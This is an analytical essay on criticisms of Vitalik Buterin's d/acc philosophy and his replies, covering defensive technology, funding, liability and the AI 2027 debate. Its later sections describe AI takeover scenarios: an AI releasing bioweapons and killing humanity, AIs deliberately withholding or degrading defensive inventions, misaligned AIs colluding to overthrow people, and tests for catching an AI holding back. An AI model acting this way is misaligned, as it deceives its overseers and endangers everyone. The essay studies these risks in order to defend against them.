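# Criticisms of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and his responses

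## What is d/acc, and what problem was it meant to solve?

d/acc is a proposal about which technologies people should develop faster and which they should discourage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published it on 27 November 2023. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, called for faster work on technologies that protect people without concentrating power, and for unusual care with artificial intelligence. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, later packed the idea into six words: "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Critics have called the proposal too vague to act on, or too cautious. Others doubt that protective technology can keep pace with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Buterin has since added to the proposal, among other things, a "soft pause", which is an emergency cut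 in the world's AI computing power.

### The quarrel of 2023

Buterin was answering *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published six weeks earlier (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen described markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward for ever, and urged people to propel it on purpose. He argued that people would die if AI were slowed at all, because AI could prevent many common causes of death. He also listed "existential risk" among the names for what he called a demoralisation campaign against technology. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read Buterin's essay as a reply that endorsed much of the manifesto but disagreed with it about AI.

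Andreessen's list of "patron saints" opens with Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its adherents want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, and that competitive markets are a civilisation's best means of finding it. He then cites a theorem from evolutionary biology that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. He concludes that regulators who suppress variety slow the whole civilisation's adaptation. He claims no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc's founders have also said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, but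 object to fear as the main guide. Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

The AI safety position is that AI could escape human control, or even cause human extinction, and that developers should not build the most powerful systems before they know how to make them safe. For years this was the view of a small research community around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. It reached a wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Two months later, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning that AI could cause human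 extinction.

Buterin agreed with much of the safety camp's diagnosis but distrusted its remedies. He thought too many plans for saving the world give a few people extreme and opaque power and rely on them to use it well. A recent example was OpenAI's board, which had tried that same month to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information, and had refused to give details until employees threatened to leave en masse. d/acc was therefore meant to reduce the dangers of new technology without creating an authority that would itself become dangerous.

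### From speed to direction

Buterin begins by arguing that delaying technological progress does harm. He points out that both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but that the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. He blames regulators for being slow to approve covid tests and vaccines against covid and malaria, and he traces China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India to the 1970s belief that growth would soon exhaust the Earth. He is uneasy about slowing down even one sector, because sectors depend on one another.

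Buterin then argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. His main exception to a century of improvement is climate change, which could cause a hundred million excess deaths by 2100, according to studies he cites. He thinks that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next generation solves, but only when people set out to solve it. Governments rescued the ozone layer by signing the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern had led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. In his view, the pursuit of profit alone would not have taken technology in those directions, which directly contradicts Andreessen's idea of the techno-capital machine.

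These are good examples of deliberate steering, but in each case people acted after the damage was visible and while they could still undo it. A technology whose first serious failure left no chance to recover would not fit this pattern, which is a large part of why Buterin treats AI separately.

Buterin's rule for choosing a direction is to favour inventions that tilt the offence-defence balance towards defenders over those that tilt it towards attackers. This balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect against attack, in one field or overall. By "attack" he means anything people do against others' interests that those others feel a need to resist.

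The "d" stands for four things. *Defensive* means favouring protection over attack. *Decentralised* means that the protection should work without a large central actor whom everyone has to trust. *Democratic* covers tools that help communities make decisions together, such as pol.is, which finds points of agreement between opposing groups. Buterin admits that he is shoehorning these tools in, since helping people agree doesn't defend them against anyone. *Differential* means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their resources, had this idea before d/acc and called it differential technology development.

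### Why defence should make people freer

Reducing deaths and destruction would be reason enough to favour defence, but Buterin also argues that places that are hard to invade tend to be better governed. Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it survive among stronger neighbours, gives its cantons great power and settles major questions by referendum. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, lived without states on similar terrain. Buterin contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppes. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he drew on the historian Sarah Paine's distinction between maritime and continental powers. Islanders can trade freely and need not fear every neighbour, so they can be more open. On the steppe, people conquer or are conquered, which leads to harsh rule. d/acc aims to use technology to give the rest of the world the defensive advantages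 of mountains and rivers.

This is suggestive evidence at best, because Buterin picks a handful of cases and credits Swiss political skill as well as the Alps. The British Empire, which he offered Wiblin as an example of a maritime power, is an awkward case because the sea that protected Britain from invaders also let it send fleets to other people's coasts. Security from attack may well let a society govern itself more gently, but it doesn't stop that society from attacking others.

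His other argument for the link rests on how groups handle harm, not on geography, so I don't find the same flaw in it.

 

Buterin had advised Gitcoin Grants, an Ethereum program that used many small contributions to decide how to divide money among public projects. Contributors could signal that a project did good but not that it did harm, so he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding. Many of them hated the idea. He concluded that communities without a central authority are bad at punishing harm and tend to end up with either mob justice or a board that decides for everyone. Defensive technology spares them some of those decisions. For example, better security software reduces the need to hunt down each hacker, and faster vaccines the need for compulsion in a pandemic.

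### Four fields of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. Within the world of atoms, he separates large-scale physical defence from biological defence, which works at a smaller scale. Within the world of bits, he calls a technology cyber defence if reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence if they can't.

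For large-scale physical defence, Buterin prioritises resilient infrastructure over missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so the ability to produce power and food locally would save more people than intercepting warheads. His example of resilient infrastructure is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. He is wary of military technology itself because its enthusiasts assume that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side.

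Buterin's example from biology is cleaner indoor air. He asked Wiblin to imagine an engineered plague in which each infected person passes the disease to 18 others. Filters and ultraviolet light in ordinary rooms might cut that number to nine or fewer before anyone changed their behaviour. At nine, the disease would still spread explosively, so he also counts on early detection and rapid vaccines to contain it.

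Cyber defence includes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A person could use one to prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of some country, and not one of a spammer's many fake accounts, without giving their name. For information defence, Buterin points to Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users attach corrections to other people's posts. The algorithm shows the notes approved by users from across the political spectrum, rather than the most popular ones, so no official has to decide what is true.

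### Why AI is the exception

Buterin thinks AI may belong with a few rare events, such as the rise of multicellular life or of humans over other apes, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. Those events went badly for those that were overtaken. People who dismiss worries about AI usually compare it to inventions such as the printing press and the aeroplane, which alarmed many people but turned out well.

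Buterin gives extinction as one danger. Almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans occupy those resources and could threaten its safety. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably care about humans in unexpected situations. Buterin calls this a speculative story with many steps, but notes that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. His own estimate of a terrible outcome was about 10 percent in 2023, and he told Wiblin the next year that it had fallen to 8 or 9 percent.

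Buterin would not be satisfied if humanity merely survived superintelligent AI. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines run everything and humans live in comfort. Buterin sees those humans as pets. He also doubts that people could stay in charge of machines much cleverer than themselves, since societies that let the machines decide would outcompete those that did not. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought this plausible but too sweeping, since humans still run competitive chess even though computers far outplay them.

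The remaining danger is tyranny. Dictators have always had limited attention and needed other people to carry out their orders, which left room for resistance. AI could remove both limits by automating surveillance and replacing soldiers who might refuse to fire with robots. Buterin told Wiblin that Russian police already let protests go ahead, then use facial recognition to identify participants and arrest them days or months later.

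### The polls, and the trouble with both obvious answers

Fear of extinction gives people a reason to support central control of AI, while fear of tyranny gives them a reason to oppose it. In November 2023, Buterin ran polls on three platforms to find out which way people lean. He asked whether respondents would rather see a technology too dangerous to release to everyone monopolised by one group or delayed by ten years. He varied the monopolist between polls, with options including a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

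Buterin grants that each poll was small and relies on the consistency of the results. Nielsen replied that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder can be expected to dislike central authority, and varying the monopolist between polls does not correct for that. Respondents also had to accept that some restriction was necessary, so the polls cannot show how many would have preferred free development, which is what e/acc supporters want. Buterin draws two rather different conclusions from the polls. Early in the essay, they make him worry that people have forgotten how much harm a decade's delay can do, and later he uses them as evidence against plans for a monopoly.

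Those plans include MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium that would be the only developer of the most advanced AI. Buterin thinks that if it succeeded, it would become a minimal world government. He wonders whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular, perhaps with exceptions for medicine and a requirement to open-source whatever remained legal. His openness to a ban shows that d/acc never ruled out prohibition.

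The opposite plan is what he calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies build many AIs and none grows strong enough to dominate. He objects that one AI could still pull far ahead. If every AI improves at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if more capable AIs improve at a faster percentage rate, that ratio grows. For example, suppose the rate is proportional to capability and the leader starts 10 percent ahead. By the time the follower has grown fivefold, the leader is 83 percent ahead. Ethereum gave him another reason for doubt. Its developers reduced the share of the network running on one dominant program from above 70 percent to under 45, but only through constant, deliberate effort, and no one could exert that kind of pressure on AIs stronger than humans.

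### Merging with AI

Buterin hopes the way out is for humans to become superintelligent themselves. The first step is ordinary software that lets a person and an AI revise a picture or a plan together, instead of the person typing one request and accepting the result. Brain-computer interfaces would later shorten the exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. Because brain-computer interfaces would read and write thoughts, he wants open-source developers to lead the work. He argues that human judgement at every step should make the combined system less likely to go astray, and that the programme gives engineers something to build, whereas the safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

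Wiblin doubted that merging humans with AI would work, for two reasons. Dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, long before the interfaces were ready. Even if they were ready in time, competition would favour AI without the human part, just as nobody would make an airliner faster by building it around a bird. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify and intelligence is not, that humans evolved for complicated social life, and that developers already build AI out of human text and video. This is a fair reply about the near term, but he conceded that competitive pressure might win in the end. If so, merging would secure human agency only if someone also restrained the AIs that did not merge, which again raises the question of who would have the power to do that.

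The essay appealed to people who otherwise agreed on little. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known AI-safety meme account had ever shared approvingly. Buterin had sought this broad appeal, telling accelerationists that d/acc was a more selective kind of e/acc and effective altruists that it was their own idea with more emphasis on democracy. Wiblin asked him about the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it hadn't chosen a side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more by influencing what builders choose to build than by only pushing for development to go faster or slower.

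## Is it clear which technologies count as defensive, and who would pay for them?

Builders can follow Buterin's advice only if they can tell which technologies are defensive and find someone to pay for them, and critics doubt they can do either. Critics also question whether strong protection in one field, such as computing, could make up for weak protection in another, such as biology.

### Dual-use technology

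Nielsen thinks that most technologies in some sense serve both attack and protection (they are "dual-use"). Buterin had admitted in 2023 that his categories were imperfect. He counted nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral. Nielsen replied that even this is tricky, since many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Asking whether a technology can kill or save people doesn't reliably classify it either. A group that withholds a vaccine can cause deaths, yet nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen found it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

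A line in Buterin's 2025 essay suggests a better test. He wants tools that inherently help builders and protectors more than destroyers, and that keep people safe even if the wrong side is in charge. One way to apply this is to ask who would gain if everyone had the tool, including attackers. Vaccines pass easily because an enemy who also has the vaccine can do little harm with it.

Automated bug-finding is harder to classify, because the same program lets a developer repair security flaws and a hacker exploit them. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued that a good enough bug-finder would favour defenders even if both sides had it. Developers would run it automatically before releasing any code, so hackers who ran it afterwards would find nothing. He said in 2024 that this future felt far away, but that AI can go from no ability at a task to superhuman ability within five years.

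His argument works for new software whose developers run the bug-finding program. It is much weaker for old software in hospitals and factories, which may no longer have a maintainer. A hacker can exploit a flaw on the day the program finds it, while the owner may wait years for a fix. Whether bug-finding counts as defensive therefore depends on who gets the program first and how fast owners can install fixes.

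Military drones are even harder to classify. Buterin noted that Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Sea drones did some of that damage. Buterin warned against such weapons, even though making a coast harder to invade seems to be what d/acc should promote. An engineer who goes into military technology because of Ukraine may find a year later that "something completely different is happening in Gaza", and cannot know what the next war will be.

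This is a sensible warning, but it adds a second criterion. Buterin sets the drones aside because of who might use them later, regardless of their effect on the offence-defence balance. Imagining that everyone has them doesn't clearly show whether they are defensive, since they would threaten merchant ships as well as invasion fleets. d/acc therefore gives a drone engineer a reason to hesitate but doesn't settle whether to build them.

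Builders can also misjudge what they are making. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which an American hydrogen bomb produced a blast of 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. Nielsen also extends the dual-use objection from products to knowledge. Nottingham quotes his claim that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use" and his comparison of making powerful AI safe to making matches "safe" for fire. If he is right, people may be able to classify products such as air filters and missiles as defensive or offensive, but not the science behind them. Research into how a virus evades the immune system, for example, would help both a vaccine designer and a weapon designer.

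Buterin broadened the label in 2025 when he added technologies that help people "thrive" to those that help them "survive". He argued that the same work often does both. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also keep a village running when supplies fail, and cheap medical imaging could find blood clots and also support brain-computer interfaces. This overlap is encouraging for anyone who hopes to sell defensive technology, but it means almost any useful invention could qualify. Buterin reports that some people already call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

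The label still clearly fits many technologies, including indoor air cleaning, vaccines and formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. Those cases are enough for a builder looking for something useful to do, but a government deciding what to subsidise or restrict would need a more precise definition, because companies would gain or lose money depending on whether they met it.

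### Can one field make up for another?

Wiblin asked Buterin about an objection from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction at once, and argues that if even one direction gives attackers a decisive advantage, that could destabilise the world or cause human extinction. Buterin replied that fields that favour defenders can compensate for one that favours attackers. Cannons made castles useless, he said, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

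The example is unconvincing because Buterin himself classes nuclear weapons as favouring attack, and countries protect themselves from them mainly by threatening to retaliate, which is not defence in his sense. He also doesn't explain how strong defences in one area would make up for weak ones in another. Secure computers, for example, don't stop a virus from spreading between people.

A strong defense in one field can make up for a weak one in another when an attack has to pass through both. An AI with no laboratory of its own might have to hack into one to make a pathogen, so better computer security would also protect people from the disease. Buterin made a similar point when he told Wiblin that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every disaster scenario in which a superintelligent AI hacks things. But better computer security would not give the same protection against terrorists who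 already have a laboratory.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cyberattack and a biological attack each have an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding. If a catastrophe requires both, the risk is 4 percent, and perfect computer security reduces it to zero. If either is enough and the attackers try both, the risk is 36 percent, and perfect computer security reduces it only to 20 percent. Dai's objection concerns the second case, and Buterin's reply fails in that case.

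Buterin's 2025 essay comes closer to an answer because it gives each danger its own defence: cybersecurity against hacking, biodefence against engineered plagues, and information defence against manipulation. A strong defence can also more plausibly make up for a weak one in the same field than in a different field. Wiblin pointed out that nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness, as a developer can with faulty code. Buterin added that detectors tuned to covid would catch a modified covid virus much more easily than an unfamiliar virus. But air filters and ultraviolet light work without anyone identifying the germ, so they could partly make up for slow detection or a late vaccine.

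Nielsen worries most about dangers that no defence could offset, which he calls "recipes for ruin". These are technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for avoiding discoveries. In the interview, Buterin thought that technology might end up reasonably good for defenders but that the way there could be dangerous, and he was open to slowing particular sectors if the next decade showed it was necessary. If that may be necessary, then the idea that defences in one field will make up for dangers in another is a hope, and d/acc needs some way to restrain a field where that hope fails.

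### Why would anyone comply?

Even builders who agree on what is defensive need a reason to choose it over something more profitable. Buterin doesn't think the profit motive alone is enough, but Nielsen objected that he never specifies how markets would have to change. Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen's example is the covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He mentions a price on carbon as the kind of change he means, and suggests taxing AI in response to the harms it does. Tanglao (2024), in *Michael Nielsen*, quotes Nielsen's advice a year later to work on "non-market safety" and on aligning civilisation with differential technology development.

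Without such a change, d/acc depends on people building defensive technology because others who share the philosophy admire them for it. That admiration would have to continue for generations after Buterin and his present followers have died, and outweigh whatever people could gain by ignoring it. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but markets reward the people who take part in them, whereas d/acc in its 2023 form asked people to give up rewards.

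Buterin accepts much of this criticism. He told Wiblin that funding was one of the two main criticisms he had heard, and he wondered what "should" could mean when investors want money and governments want votes at the next election. He had seen the problem within Ethereum. When he recommends something in a blog post, people tend to redescribe what they were already doing as part of his vision, so he gets perhaps 10 percent new behaviour and 90 percent new descriptions. He said that good ideas need "teeth", and that people who care about the goals should apply them. He added that this is true of any ideology. He is right, but d/acc had nothing comparable to the courts and police that enforce laws.

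After the essay, Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a programme for defensive technology that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin had already backed work on airborne disease before he wrote the essay. In 2021 he gave a covid relief group in India a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency he had received as a gift. He expected the group to raise at most $25 million from it, but the group raised $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi, which funds open-source work on masks, testing and air filtering.

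Nobody can plan on windfalls to fund defensive technologies. Buterin told Wiblin that many useful protections against disease would cost governments at most about $5 billion and require no coercion, yet governments were not paying for them. Dourado (2024) was more hopeful in *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, arguing that private actors have provided many public goods in the past. These precedents make d/acc more plausible, but it still has to be worked out which of them would suit vaccines or computer security.

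### Making people pay for harm

In January 2025, Buterin proposed legal liability as a way to give d/acc some force. He preferred it to rules aimed at particular kinds of AI because those rules go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, by the figure Buterin cites. Liability avoids this problem because it depends on the damage done, not on how the system was built.

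Buterin would place liability on users first, since they decide what an AI does. If users had to pay for damage their AI caused, they would want AI that follows their instructions closely, and developers would have a reason to build tools instead of independent agents. He also fears that developers, if they bore all the liability, might keep their code secret, demand identity documents or refuse to serve whole regions.

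One objection to holding users liable is that a user may be poor or anonymous, and so unable to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin answers that the average customer is worth suing, so developers would still want to offer products that keep customers out of court. He concedes that this is not enough, and would extend liability to developers and to deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. He argues that people who keep control of what they build should have to use some of that control, say 20 percent, for the public's purposes. People who give up control, for example by publishing open weights that anyone can download and run, would have a smaller obligation.

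Buterin suggests making owners liable for harm done with equipment that an AI hijacks. If an AI broke into a laboratory and used it to make a pathogen, the laboratory's owner would have to pay for the damage. This partly answers Nielsen's objection, because every laboratory and data centre would have a financial reason to buy better security. It also avoids the dual-use problem, because a court could consider what harm someone caused without deciding whether a technology was defensive.

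Liability is least effective against the disasters that worry Buterin most. Courts award damages after the harm, and if everyone died, no one would be left to sue. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability for a trillion-dollar disaster deters it little more than liability for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Buterin does not say whether an owner who took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay, which would matter a great deal to a small hospital. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and admits that liability would not cover them. He calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

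### Paying for public goods

The threat of a lawsuit may lead a laboratory to buy better locks, but it won't fund an open-source vaccine that anyone can copy. Buterin points out that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, which he thinks damages public trust. He also admits that d/acc makes the funding problem worse, because avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. He has therefore worked on ways for large groups to fund projects together.

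Quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, adds money from a shared pot to individual donations and favours projects with many supporters. In the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 produce a total of $10,000, while a single donation of $100 produces only $100. The formula assumes that donors act independently. Two rich donors working together can drain almost the whole pot, so Buterin designed a version that caps the matching money for each pair of donors. Someone who controls *k* accounts can then extract at most an amount proportional to *k*². This limits fraud, but critics complain that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which visible apps win money and the obscure software they depend on gets none.

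Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, instead has a small group of experts reward projects for work they have already done. That makes popularity matter less but personal ties to the experts matter more. Buterin's latest attempt, deep funding, asks jurors only to compare how much two projects contributed to a third, because he thinks people are bad at judging total value. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Each juror makes only a small random sample of the comparisons. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the system gives most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

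This should work best for software, where jurors can see which programs depend on which. Defence against rare disasters is harder to judge, since a warning system for a plague that never came has no record of success to compare. A larger problem is that all these methods divide up money someone has already given, and give nobody a reason to contribute the first $5 billion. They could still help a willing donor or government spend well, and they might reassure people who distrust officials to choose the projects.

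## Can defence keep pace with superintelligent AI?

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his 2023 essay had drawn two main criticisms, one about funding and the other about time. The second was that his defensive technologies make sense if superintelligence is 50 years away but might not if it is five. He answered that he gave some probability to five years, some to 50 and some to 500. He also thought the slow projects were worth starting in any case, because they give people something to do with whatever time they manage to gain. In July 2025 he addressed a much harder case, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years and may kill everyone by 2030.

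### The AI 2027 scenario

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years. In their story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, the United States slows down at a critical moment so that people can follow the leading AI's reasoning, and humanity does well. In the other, OpenBrain carries on, wrongly believing that its AI is "aligned", meaning that it wants what people want it to want. An AI named Consensus-1 ends up running the world. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories, until humans get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the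 survivors.

Most critics of *AI 2027* disputed its dates. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) said that he too expected superhuman AI later than 2027, but he set aside both the dates and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He objected that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged. Yet its timeline has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, including in the ending where everyone dies. Buterin wanted to see what happens when both sides get "AI superpowers".

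### Germs, code and persuasion

Buterin would combine several modest protections against airborne disease. He guesses that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they need to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

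An 18-fold cut in transmission would be only just enough to stop an outbreak growing if each carrier would otherwise infect 18 others, since each would then infect one. A year earlier, Buterin had told Wiblin only that cleaner air might halve transmission or do somewhat better. If it only halved transmission, instead of cutting it fourfold, each carrier would still infect two people. An engineered germ could also be more contagious than measles.

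Buterin also wants devices that continuously sequence viruses in the environment. Standard PCR tests can detect only known sequences, but broader sequencing could detect new ones, so a bioweapon would be unlikely to spread worldwide undetected. He concedes that people in 2025 could not install all this quickly. But he argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings.

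Buterin thinks defence might deter a superintelligent AI, though he doesn't claim that humans would win a war against it. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if the attack had a high chance of partly failing. That seems right for an AI in a hurry, but a patient one could wait until it had found a way round the sensors, so deterrence might only postpone the attack. Buterin also admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules), though he doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly.

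None of this works if Consensus-1 commands all the police and soldiers, can hack every country's defences at once, or can convince people that they need no defences. Buterin is unsure who would control physical security, which he thinks depends on whether governments buy everything from one supplier or use local and open-source technology. He is more optimistic about hacking than most experts are. Besides his earlier argument about bug-finding tools, he argues that only a small part of all code matters here. He says consumer software will stay buggy because companies prefer new features to higher security, but people can hold the systems that keep them alive, and the chips inside those systems, to a much stricter standard. He also cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled the figures, so they add little support.

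Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin's better argument is that either these copies could write code without security flaws, in which case secure code is possible in that world, or superintelligence would be far weaker than the authors suppose. But the copies belong to the attacker, and the argument gives no reason why they would share secure code with defenders.

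To counter superhuman persuasion, Buterin wants everyone to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have a slightly less capable analyst on their side. Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans for scams and rumours on the user's phone, is an early attempt. Since universal adoption would take too long, he would accept starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. He also wants an internet less dominated by a few platforms. His answer to persuasion is the weakest part of his case, because when two advisers disagree and both are much cleverer than the person they advise, that person has few ways of telling which one to believe.

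### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his own annotations, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and denied that the story contradicts itself. In the 2028 he imagines, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so no independent runner-up exists to install the filters. The medical breakthroughs do happen, but nearly all of them come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, which are working together towards goals that humans don't share. Nor can anyone hand out loyal AI analysts, because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

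Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that if a defensive technology would block a takeover, the allied AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He doubted that even hundreds of AI companies would solve the problem, because they would train their systems by similar methods on similar data.

Demski's objection seriously weakens the case for Buterin's more futuristic defences, such as a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them as threats appear. Such a device would be unsafe to wear if a hostile superintelligence had designed it. The objection applies less to simpler defences such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which engineers already understand and can test with ordinary instruments. It is therefore also a reason to build those simpler defences early, while people can still check them without help from an AI they might not trust.

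Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might seize power, wondered whether an AI could hold back inventions without being caught. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts proposed an excellent project that the AI had left out, the staff would have evidence that it was holding back and could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that many people would like OpenAI to pioneer ways of limiting its own power, and it does little about this, yet no consensus forms that the company is evil because people disagree about what it should be doing. Similarly, an AI could fund many showy d/acc projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

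Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk, thought the analogy undermined Kokotajlo's argument. He argued that pressure from most of civil society and the American government would change OpenAI's behaviour, and that a company's entire staff has similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo conceded the point, but he was imagining leaders who trust the AI and a few junior employees who don't. Davidson's test takes little effort and is worth running, but it can only expose omissions that human experts can notice, and someone has to be suspicious enough to run it.

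Finnveden himself worried that several superintelligences might all be misaligned and join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. In that case, having many AIs would protect people only if at least one of them had a reason to side with humans. Davidson asked why none would. One AI could inform on the rest for a reward, and humans have courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas conspirators have every reason to distrust each other. Finnveden favoured offering such deals, but he put the chance that humans would offer AIs a large share of future resources below 50 percent, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also expected that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson agreed that AIs would probably become better at making deals than humans, but said an AI with modest wants might accept an offer from just a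 few people.

Kokotajlo accepted that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that defences might prevent everyone from being killed at once. But he argued that a France with an unhackable power grid would still have to fight an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo would too, where that is feasible, but he noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks safety from superintelligence depends on making sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

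Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where the AI was that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that after covid, governments didn't even shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next disaster. His examples concern people's willingness to build defences more than what is technically possible. But defences protect people only if someone builds them, and Buterin's own complaint that governments won't pay for cheap protections against disease supports Yudkowsky here.

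Kokotajlo agreed that if AI takes longer to arrive, there is "more room for defensive tech to be developed and deployed". He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, running to 2035, in which misaligned AIs try to take over and fail. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the loyal analysts, because nobody would be able to build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

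### How a small lead grows

Kokotajlo thought a friendly superintelligence could foil a biological attack if it was close enough behind the hostile one, but that a six-month lag was probably too long. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, since a takeover and building physical defences would both take years.

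Buterin's warning to Wiblin that a small lead can widen helps explain this disagreement. Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays at 1.1. If growth is instead proportional to the square of capability, so that *x′ = x²*, an AI that starts at *x₀* reaches *x₀*/(1 − *x₀t*) at time *t*. By *t* = 0.9, the leader is at 1.1/0.01 = 110 and the follower is at 1/0.1 = 10, so the ratio has grown from 1.1 to 11.

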